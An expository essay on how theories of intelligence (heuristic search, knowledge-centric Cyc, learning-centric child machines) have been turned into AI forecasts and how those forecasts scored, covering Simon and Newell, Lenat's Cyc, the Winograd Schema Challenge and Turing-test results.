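# How well theories of what intelligence requires have predicted AI progress

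## How a theory of intelligence becomes a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Researchers have been predicting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. Some of their predictions start from a theory of what intelligence requires, such as a large store of knowledge or enough computing power. The forecaster estimates when machines will have it and predicts that the milestone will be reached then. This is called a theory-based forecast, or mechanistic forecast. Other forecasters take a quantity with years of measurements, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and project its growth forward. This is called trend extrapolation, and it requires little opinion about why the quantity is growing.

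Three views of intelligence lie behind most of the theory-based forecasts in this history. One is the knowledge-centric view, that intelligence depends mainly on how much a system knows about the world. Someone who hears that a customer left a restaurant without paying can follow the story because they know many ordinary facts about restaurants, money and hunger. A program that lacks those facts will misread the story, however well it reasons. People who hold this view tend to want to write the facts down, as the builders of Cyc, a hand-made database of common sense, have done since 1984. The forecast then depends on how many facts a system needs and how fast people can enter them.

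The learning-centric view holds that intelligence depends on the right general way of learning. Children start with few facts and pick up the rest, so proponents expect a good enough learner to collect its own knowledge. It is hard to derive dates from this view because the missing piece is an idea, and nobody can measure how much of an idea the field already has. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, separate goals that need "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need insight. Project managers can often predict grind quite well. As an example of insight, the paper uses the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, and asks how anyone would predict the date of its proof.

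On the scaling-centric view, known learning methods become intelligent with enough computation, enough data and a large enough model. Anyone can plot the growth of all three, so this view is the easiest to turn into a date. Armstrong and colleagues point out that most forecasts based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, assume that sustained work will be enough, without new insights.

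Trend extrapolation is the alternative to all of these. It doesn't require the forecaster to be right about intelligence, but it is harder to criticize. A critic can check a causal model's assumptions one by one, whereas a trend's only assumption is that the pattern will continue. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does fairly well on that test.

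### From a theory to a date

A complete theory-based forecast has five steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Name the ingredient that intelligence requires. Here it is computation.
2. Choose a measure of it, such as operations per second.
3. Estimate how much intelligence needs. This value is the threshold. Suppose it is 1,000 times what the best machine has today.
4. Estimate how fast the quantity grows. Suppose it doubles every 18 months.
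5. Read off the date. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the wait is about 15 years.

In general, if Q is the amount available now, T the threshold and d the doubling time, the wait is d × log₂(T/Q). Because of the logarithm, the date is much less sensitive to errors in T than to errors in d. With a doubling time of 18 months, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years. A doubling time of three years instead would double the wait, to 30 years. If intelligence also needs a second ingredient that the forecaster left out, the date is meaningless.

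The arithmetic can make such a forecast look more objective than it is. An expert might expect AI when computers reach a certain power, and use Moore's law to estimate the year. The growth rate comes from data, but Armstrong and colleagues note that the forecast still relies on the expert's opinion that this much power will lead to AI.

A date forecast goes through all five steps. A limit forecast stops after the first. The forecaster names the ingredient, says that a certain kind of system lacks it, and concludes that such systems will never do some stated thing. This is also a prediction, just as the conservation of energy implies that nobody will ever build a working perpetual motion machine. Sometimes a critic has to extract the testable claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a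 statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. His argument sets no limit on what we could observe a machine doing. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim that can be tested, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI.

### Simon and Newell's forecasts of 1958

The best-known early forecasts came from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had turned to computing, and Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for theorems in formal logic. Simon presented the forecasts in an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, which was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

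Their theory was that thinking is heuristic search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for picking out promising options when there are too many to check. Simon liked to explain it with chess, as in his interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*. A player has perhaps 20 possible moves, the opponent has 20 replies to each, and after one more move there are 8,000 positions to consider. Grandmasters seldom look at more than 100, so they must be selecting which ones to consider. A programmer who can write down the rules they use can program a computer to follow them.

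Newell and Simon later stated the theory as two hypotheses in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The first is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that holds physical patterns standing for things, together with processes that create and change those patterns. The second is that these systems solve problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution.

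The two men predicted from this that four things would happen within ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

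Simon and Newell's forecast lacks the middle of the five steps. They named an ingredient and gave a date, but offered no measure of heuristic skill and no threshold. Their growth rate was an impression of "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They admitted that there were still very few successful programs. One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors, one played fair checkers and several played rudimentary chess. Hans Berliner, who later built a strong chess program, had read about the program behind the forecast. He recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed because he knew too much about chess.

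The chess forecast came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. In 1994, Simon had told Stewart that it would take 40 years instead of ten, which was right. He defended his original forecast by saying that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came.

It is harder to settle whether Deep Blue won by the method Simon had named. According to Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001), Simon was pleased by the win but disappointed that it came from brute force instead of heuristic search. But Simon and Toshinori Munakata credit chess knowledge in their half of a two-part commentary, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997). Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its match with Kasparov the year before. Looking one move further ahead, for one side, multiplies the number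 of positions by four or five, so doubling the speed adds at most half of such a move. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play.

That is a good account of one year's improvement, but it leaves out how well the machine already played. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster, by Simon's own figure, examines about 100 in all. Early programs that searched as people do, trying a few plausible moves, often overlooked good ones and played badly. Knowledge and selection helped Deep Blue, but the theory gave no reason to expect that a champion machine would need so much speed.

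The theorem took longer still. When he spoke to Stewart, Simon counted it as done by 1967 but didn't name the theorem. One candidate is in *Semi-Automated Mathematics*, which describes a 1960s program that worked with a mathematician to solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. More than forty years after the forecast, Colton examined it in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* and concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important. The closest case was probably the Robbins conjecture, another problem in algebra. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* reports that a program called EQP proved it in October 1996 after a search of about eight days. However, people had supplied the conjecture.

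An important new theorem arrived in 2026, 59 years after the deadline. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and his colleagues had picked as an example of something unpredictable. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

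A strict reader of "discover and prove" might still not count this as fulfilling the forecast, since Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Either way, the method differed from the Logic Theorist's. Claude is a neural network that learned from vast amounts of data, while the Logic Theorist followed rules of thumb that its programmers had written.

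For music, Simon relied on a small experiment of his own. He played recordings of computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and they found the music "aesthetically interesting". He told Stewart that this passed his test. But his 1957 talk had already mentioned music from the Illinois computer and a competent judge who found it aesthetically interesting. By that standard, the forecast had more or less come true before he made it. He had predicted acceptance by critics and considerable value, and the opinions of a few musicians he chose himself do not establish that. There is therefore no secure date for the forecast's fulfilment. The route to the result is less of a problem, since a program that composes by rules of counterpoint is close to what the theory described.

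The psychology forecast failed as written. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect early converts, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In the mid-1960s its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, and staff spent 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. In 1976 Newell and Simon wrote that information processing was the leading point of view in cognitive psychology. That was a large success, but the forecast had covered most theories in all of psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the mind as a kind of program only once they had personal computers of their own, from the late 1970s. Simon found this explanation of the delay convincing.

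Simon still defended his forecasts in a 1998 email, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He counted three of the four as correct within the ten years, though a strict reader could defend a count of zero.

### Scoring by surprise

A sensible way to settle such a disagreement is to compare how surprised a believer in each theory would have been by what happened. To do this, we divide the probability one forecaster gave to the actual event by the probability the other gave. If A gave it 40% and B gave it 4%, the event favours A by ten to one. The table gives the probabilities that three imaginary forecasters in 1957 assigned to different dates for the first computer chess champion.

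| Period | Ten-year optimist | Believer in slow progress | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1967 | 80% | 5% | 1% |
| 1968–1987 | 15% | 35% | 2% |
| 1988–2007 | 4% | 40% | 2% |
| Later or never | 1% | 20% | 95% |

A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997. That result favours the believer in slow progress over the optimist by ten to one, and the optimist over the sceptic by two to one. How well Simon's chess forecast scores therefore depends partly on which forecast it is compared with. Even though it was thirty years out, it can score better than a forecast that no machine would ever beat the champion.

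Surprise can also be measured in bits: if someone gave an event probability p and it happens, their surprise is −log₂ p bits. The surprise was therefore 4.6 bits for the optimist and 1.3 bits for the believer in slow progress. Over several events, the ratios multiply and the bits add up, provided that each probability takes account of the earlier events. That condition matters here because Simon and Newell drew all four forecasts from one theory and one impression of the pace of research. Four failures would therefore count for less than four separate mistakes.

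Most forecasters in this history gave no probabilities, so someone has to reconstruct them afterwards, knowing the outcome. People tend to remember having been right, and Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction only by its wording at the time, never by the author's later explanations, such as Simon's defense of the music forecast. A scorer can also look at side remarks and ask which theory made them more natural. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* does this for a debate about how suddenly AI might improve. Such remarks are better than nothing, but they are weaker evidence than a record of stated odds.

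A single number also doesn't show whether a forecaster was right about the outcome, the date or the cause. On chess, Simon and Newell got the outcome right, the date wrong and the cause at best partly right. The cause matters because forecasters carry it over to their next prediction. The first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, according to a later history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts. The machine that eventually succeeded at chess used special chips and an enormous stock of chess knowledge, and the hardest part of that achievement was of little use for anything else. If general heuristics had been enough, machines might soon have managed other kinds of thinking too.

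Vague wording is the most common problem in scoring forecasts. The stated cause can be vague as well as the predicted outcome. For example, "generate candidates and test them" describes the Logic Theorist, but read loosely it describes almost any method of solving problems, including those of 2026. Vagueness also makes it easier for forecasters to score their own predictions too generously. Luu's *futurist predictions* cites the claim that the futurist Ray Kurzweil got 86% of 147 predictions right, which counts 12 that were only "essentially correct". When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but his own scoring of them did badly.

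Another problem is selection, because writers repeat the failures that make good stories, and some of those stories are not true. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough clear errors in the article to doubt its reporting. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, by contrast, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Collections of past predictions are partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

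The last problem is that some milestones have not yet resolved. Short-dated forecasts come due first, so an early count of failures will consist largely of optimists, while people who predicted long delays have not yet had the chance to be wrong. Limit forecasts are even harder to score, because one working system can refute them but waiting can never prove them right. Scores can also change. A careful judge would have marked the theorem forecast as a failure in 2020 and would have had to revise that mark before the end of 2026.

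## Forecasts from the view that intelligence is mostly knowledge

Simon and Newell had expected progress to come from good rules for searching. Douglas Lenat, a younger computer scientist, built programs on much the same idea for about ten years. He concluded that the rules mattered less than the stock of facts they had to work with, and he used that theory to make a forecast that specified a quantity, a growth rate and a date.

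### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat's first well-known program, AM, looked for interesting mathematics. He started it in the mid-1970s with about 100 simple concepts, such as sets, and a few hundred heuristics. Under one heuristic, AM tried a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. The program kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for interest, did the one with the highest score, and added any new tasks that resulted. In this way it arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After a while, though, it produced only trivial results.

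AM could not invent new heuristics, so Lenat wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller*, a game of space battles, and won. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, because he went through the program's work every morning and threw out its bad rules. Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of computing time on half a dozen subjects, and then, like AM, it stopped producing new ideas.

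Lenat explained why in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), written with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. They had expected computing time to be the limit, but decided that both programs had started with too little knowledge. People learn something new by connecting it to something similar that they already know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The child is wrong, but has connected the car to something familiar. A program that knows very little can make few such connections, so it learns slowly and continues to know very little.

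AM may have stopped for a different reason. Lenat and John Seely Brown had argued a few years earlier that AM did well partly because it stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. A small change to a Lisp program for a mathematical function often gives another meaningful function, but the same kind of change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. If that was why AM stopped, a large store of everyday facts would not obviously have helped. Lenat gave Eurisko a new language to deal with this problem, and it still stopped producing new ideas, which supports his explanation. Even so, two programs by one author are a small sample for a theory of learning.

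### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle is that a system does difficult tasks well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Their best example is Dendral, a 1960s program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Facts about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to 14,715,814. Rules for reading one kind of measurement left 1,284,792, and basic chemistry left 1,074,648. Rules for reading a second kind of measurement left just one, so it no longer mattered how well the program could search.

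Many expert systems became competent in their subject with only 50 to 1,000 rules, but they could make ridiculous mistakes outside it. A program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that an old car with reddish spots had measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum responded with the Breadth Hypothesis, which says that in unexpected situations a problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. Much of the general knowledge consists of things people rarely tell each other, such as that water flows downhill.

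The claims so far make knowledge necessary for intelligence, but Lenat and Feigenbaum's forecast also required it to be nearly sufficient. They therefore added a hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is", that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated method of control that researchers have yet to discover. If it does need one, their forecast left out something intelligence requires.

*When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) describes two ways for a machine to get the knowledge. Researchers could work out everything evolution has built into a newborn child, give it to a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Or they could "prime the pump" by writing down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer expects every reader to know. Lenat chose the second. Babies seem to learn a great deal from nothing, which is an objection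 to his theory. He and Feigenbaum had replied that a baby's brain is far from blank, and that working out what it starts with was probably beyond twentieth-century science.

### A crossover in September 1994

Lenat started the Cyc project in September 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and entered into Cyc what the writer had taken for granted. If a sentence described a factory using up coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, then generalised this to the rule that commercial products are worth more than what goes into them.

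The plan assumed that people enter facts at a fairly constant rate, while a program would read faster the more it already knew. Entering facts by hand would therefore be faster at first, but reading would eventually overtake it, and from then on the system could collect most of its knowledge from text. After learning everything that people know, it would have to do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum had no measurements of how reading speed would rise, because every existing program knew so little that its learning curve was still more or less flat.

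Lenat and Feigenbaum had three estimates of how much knowledge they would have to enter. Thirty thousand encyclopedia articles, with 30 frames each, came to 900,000 frames, where a frame is a record of one concept and its properties. Marvin Minsky's guess of four new long-term memories an hour, from birth to adulthood, gave about 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project had a figure of the same order. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a knowledge base of under a million frames would bring a significant gain in performance, and that building it would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. But all three estimates were of how much a person knows, not of how much a program must know before it can read.

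In his 1989 article, Lenat predicted that Cyc would grow from about half a million entries to 5 million by the middle of 1990, and then double about every 16 months to reach 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he wrote, it would become cost-effective for the system to learn mostly on its own and from online texts. Since the plan had always allowed ten years, he gave September 1, 1994, as a "tongue-in-cheek" answer to the question in his title.

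He was joking about the day but serious about the year, since he also expected other researchers to accept him as a learning researcher again in the late 1990s. He and Feigenbaum had been more careful in 1987. They ranked their claims by confidence, from "overwhelming" evidence for the Knowledge Principle down to "suggestive" evidence that anyone could complete the programme before 2000. A fair scorer should therefore penalise them more if the principle failed than if they missed the date.

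### What happened to Cyc

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc had about a million handwritten axioms and about 100,000 concepts, and had taken 100 person-years of work. He had forecast a hundredfold increase in entries over about five years, but on these figures the number had only doubled. The crossover had not happened either, though Lenat wrote that Cyc was now moving towards it and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

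Part of the shortfall may be due to a change in what was counted, because the team had switched from frames to a form of logic after finding frames awkward for statements about what one country believes another country wants. Lenat also called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, so a single rule that different occupations seldom overlap could replace a million statements such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers". He was right, but this also makes the number of entries a poor measure of knowledge, and he had based his forecast on that number.

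Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how this kind of logic works. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks.) Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the woman is smiling. The program assumes that she is not and looks for a contradiction. It has rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Together these rules contradict the assumption, so she is smiling, though only probably, because each rule has exceptions. The chain of rules also serves as an explanation of the answer.

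Lenat formed a company, Cycorp, and carried on for almost three more decades. Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions by 2017. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives final totals of 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The project took ten times the labour and four times the money of the 1987 estimate. Cyc grew from one million assertions in 1995 to 30 million in the early 2020s, doubling every five or six years. More staff would probably not have helped much, because total output usually fell when Cycorp tried larger teams.

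In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced that Cyc was ready for use. Cyc had customers. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it took statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases and searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. But most of its publicly known uses were jobs that ordinary expert systems and databases also do. Cyc never appeared on public benchmarks, and although it had outside supporters, such as the economist Robin Hanson, few researchers adopted it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this was possibly because the system was closed. Because it was closed, outsiders also never got the most useful evidence, which would have been a series of reading tests at one million, ten million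 and thirty million assertions.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

A public test of common sense did appear in 2010, when the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). In the best-known item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Almost everyone answers the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

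Every item belongs to a pair like this, in which changing one or two words changes what the pronoun refers to. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. This rules out a sentence in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining pairs seemed to require knowledge of how objects and people behave.

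The items were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour. The standard collection has only 273 or 285 sentences, depending on the version, but that is plenty to distinguish human performance from guessing.

| Date | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only competition | 60 similar problems from published texts | 58% |
| 2018 | Handwritten rules and a search for relevant facts | Standard 273 | 57.1% |
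| May 2019 | Language model with extra training | Standard 273 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Language model with extra training | 145 related items | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | Language model with extra training | Standard 273 | 90.1% |
| – | People | Various sets | Mostly 90–96% |

The language models in the table are neural networks that learned to predict words in large amounts of text. In 1995 Lenat had used almost the same kind of question to show why Cyc was necessary. He asked who "they" are if the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, and who "they" are if it was because "they" advocated violence. He wrote that statistics and word frequencies "do not resolve such questions". He may have meant only simple word counts, which do fail. But as a limit forecast about learning from the statistics of text, his claim held for 24 years.

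Kocijan and colleagues concluded that programs had beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge without anyone having solved common sense. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines would need it too, but they now call that a mistake. Other researchers had found that word association was enough for 37 of the 273 sentences, and that scores dropped significantly under stricter conditions. Even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick out the right explanation for it. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise attributes the programs' success to weaknesses in the test that a program could exploit without human-level intelligence.

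Two facts count against the natural suspicion that the challenge's creators moved the goalposts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding, and the model that scored 90.1% had practised on tens of thousands of similar questions. Still, anyone who believed in 2012 that the test required common sense should have become at least somewhat more willing, after 2019, to think that language models had some. Kocijan and colleagues think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the same models would cope with Winograd questions on subjects that the collection leaves out. Their doubts concern models from around 2020, which later models have far surpassed.

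### Which step failed

Slow growth explains why there was no crossover in 1994, but not why there was none later, when Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, about as many as Lenat had asked for in 1989. Either his threshold must have been wrong too, or the number of assertions was the wrong measure.

Cyc may have fallen short because it still knew too little. Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough". But this could explain any failure, unless there is some sign that learning got easier as the knowledge base grew. Lenat reported such a sign in 1989, when he wrote that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter. Later totals imply a rise from about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 to about 15,000 afterwards, but the theory predicted a much steeper one. These figures are rough, because the person-years include programming and work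 for customers. At the later rate, a billion assertions would take more than 60,000 person-years, so if Cyc needed vastly more knowledge, people could not have typed it in.

Others blame Cyc's reliance on formal logic. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. There is good evidence that logic was a burden. Reasoning is very slow in a language that can express whatever people say, so Cycorp kept adding specialised reasoning programs, from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. Cyc's general theorem prover was only for questions that none of these could answer. In a footnote to his own 2023 paper, Lenat says that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly turned it off about ten years before. This is a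 problem for the hypothesis that intelligence requires only knowledge. Lenat could reply that reasoning methods are also knowledge, but people had to write those too, and the estimate of a million frames had not allowed for a thousand special programs.

However, one result from the Winograd challenge suggests that symbols could hold the necessary knowledge, and that the hard part was getting it into them. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning algorithm by Arpit Sharma that solved 84.2% of the 285 sentences when people analysed each sentence and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When a program did the analysis, the algorithm solved fewer than half. This isn't quite a fair test of a system like Cyc, which would have to find the right facts among millions of others.

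The strongest explanation is that Lenat was wrong about how a machine could acquire knowledge. He saw only two options, raising a machine like a child or first writing down all of common sense by hand. Language models do neither and learn from text from the start. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed a similar idea in 1987, when they included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes for a simpler world.

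Proponents of this view may still have been right that a learner who knows little learns slowly. By 2022 the largest models had trained on about half a trillion words, which would take a person 3,800 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Their mistake was to assume that slow learning could never achieve much. Computers became fast enough, and online text plentiful enough, for a machine to start with almost no knowledge and learn inefficiently from an enormous amount of text.

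Language models therefore show that hand-coding did not have to come first. It is less clear that they confirm the Knowledge Principle. They contain an enormous amount of knowledge, and they can handle unexpected questions that a narrow expert system could not, as the Breadth Hypothesis would predict. But someone who thought that intelligence was mostly learning would also have expected a successful learner to end up with a lot of knowledge, so this outcome hardly favours one view over the other. As models were trained on more text, they also grew larger and used more computation. Scaling laws relate a model's errors to all three and do not single out knowledge as the cause.

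Shortly before Lenat's death in 2023, he and Marcus argued that language models produce what is plausible, which is not always correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They traced such errors partly to gaps in the text that models learn from. For example, hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everyone already knows it. This difficulty is real but not decisive, since a model can infer what people leave unwritten from the many related things they do write. The examples also come from the chatbots of early 2023.

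Lenat and Marcus conclude that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine language models with Cyc's approach of explicit knowledge and logical reasoning. They say Cyc could check a language model's statements and generate millions or billions of true ones for it to train on. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus accepts that Cyc itself will not replace language models, but maintains that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. The forecast that language models alone will not become trustworthy general AI is hard to score because nobody has said how reliable a system must be to count as trustworthy.

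Lenat and Marcus also propose using language models to translate English into Cyc's logic. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked almost right to the Cyc team until they noticed that it had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. They still thought it might be close enough for Cyc to correct, and that this might take less work than having Cyc translate the English alone. In 1989 Lenat had expected a hand-built Cyc to make it possible for machines to learn from text, but by 2023 he hoped that machines that had already done so would help him finish building Cyc.

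## Forecasts from the view that intelligence is mostly learning

Lenat considered raising a machine like a child but chose to write down common sense instead. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, had faced much the same choice in 1950 and preferred the first approach.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is only part of the forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark of the Turing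 test. To pass, the machine had to deceive the questioner as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman in the same game.

### Turing's child machine

Turing began by estimating how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of that capacity held visual memories, so he said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That was roughly 6,000 times the 165,000 or so digits that the computer at Manchester could store. He expected engineers to build machines with enough storage, and he thought computers were probably fast enough already.

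Programming was the harder part. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years, and Cyc later used 2,000 without reaching its goal. He suggested programming only a child's mind, which he hoped would contain very little mechanism, and then educating it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often guess how to fix it.

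He also pointed out that each reward or punishment gives the pupil very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by these alone would suffer a great many blows, so the teacher would need another way to communicate, such as language.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He calculated the storage and typing required, but not how long people would take to find a child machine that learns well.

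### Seventy per cent after five minutes

In 2000 Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual Turing test. Judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). James Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the event, accepted in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) that the result disconfirmed Turing's prediction. But the winning program, Alice, was not the kind of machine Turing had recommended, because it picked its replies by matching patterns that people had written by hand.

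Scripted programs later came close to Turing's figure of 30%. *Turing test winner fools 25 percent of human judges* (KurzweilAI, 2008) describes a program called Elbot that fell just short. In 2014, Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with imperfect English. That met the forecast taken literally, but the character's age and limited English gave the program an excuse for strange answers.

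Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a much better test at the University of California San Diego. They released the results in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026. Nearly 500 people took part, some students and the rest paid online participants. Each questioner used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. In some games the researchers gave the language model a persona, a written description of a character and a way of talking. The table converts the figures in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* into Turing's terms.

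| Program | Questioner right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s | 77% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without the persona | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 27% |

Even without the persona, questioners correctly identified both of the stronger models less often than Turing's 70%. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, questioners picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Turing's threshold was also fairly easy to meet, since ELIZA, a program with no understanding of the conversation, came within seven points of it.

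Bergen suspected that the models could act human but could not work out for themselves what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finnish by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona. They had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the model. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. Specialists may be harder to fool. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

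Turing's forecast was therefore right about the outcome but roughly 25 years early. The delay might be nearer 23 years. *Who are you?* describes a 2023 game with over 1.5 million players in which people facing a bot identified it correctly only 60% of the time. However, those chats lasted two minutes, and each player saw only one partner.

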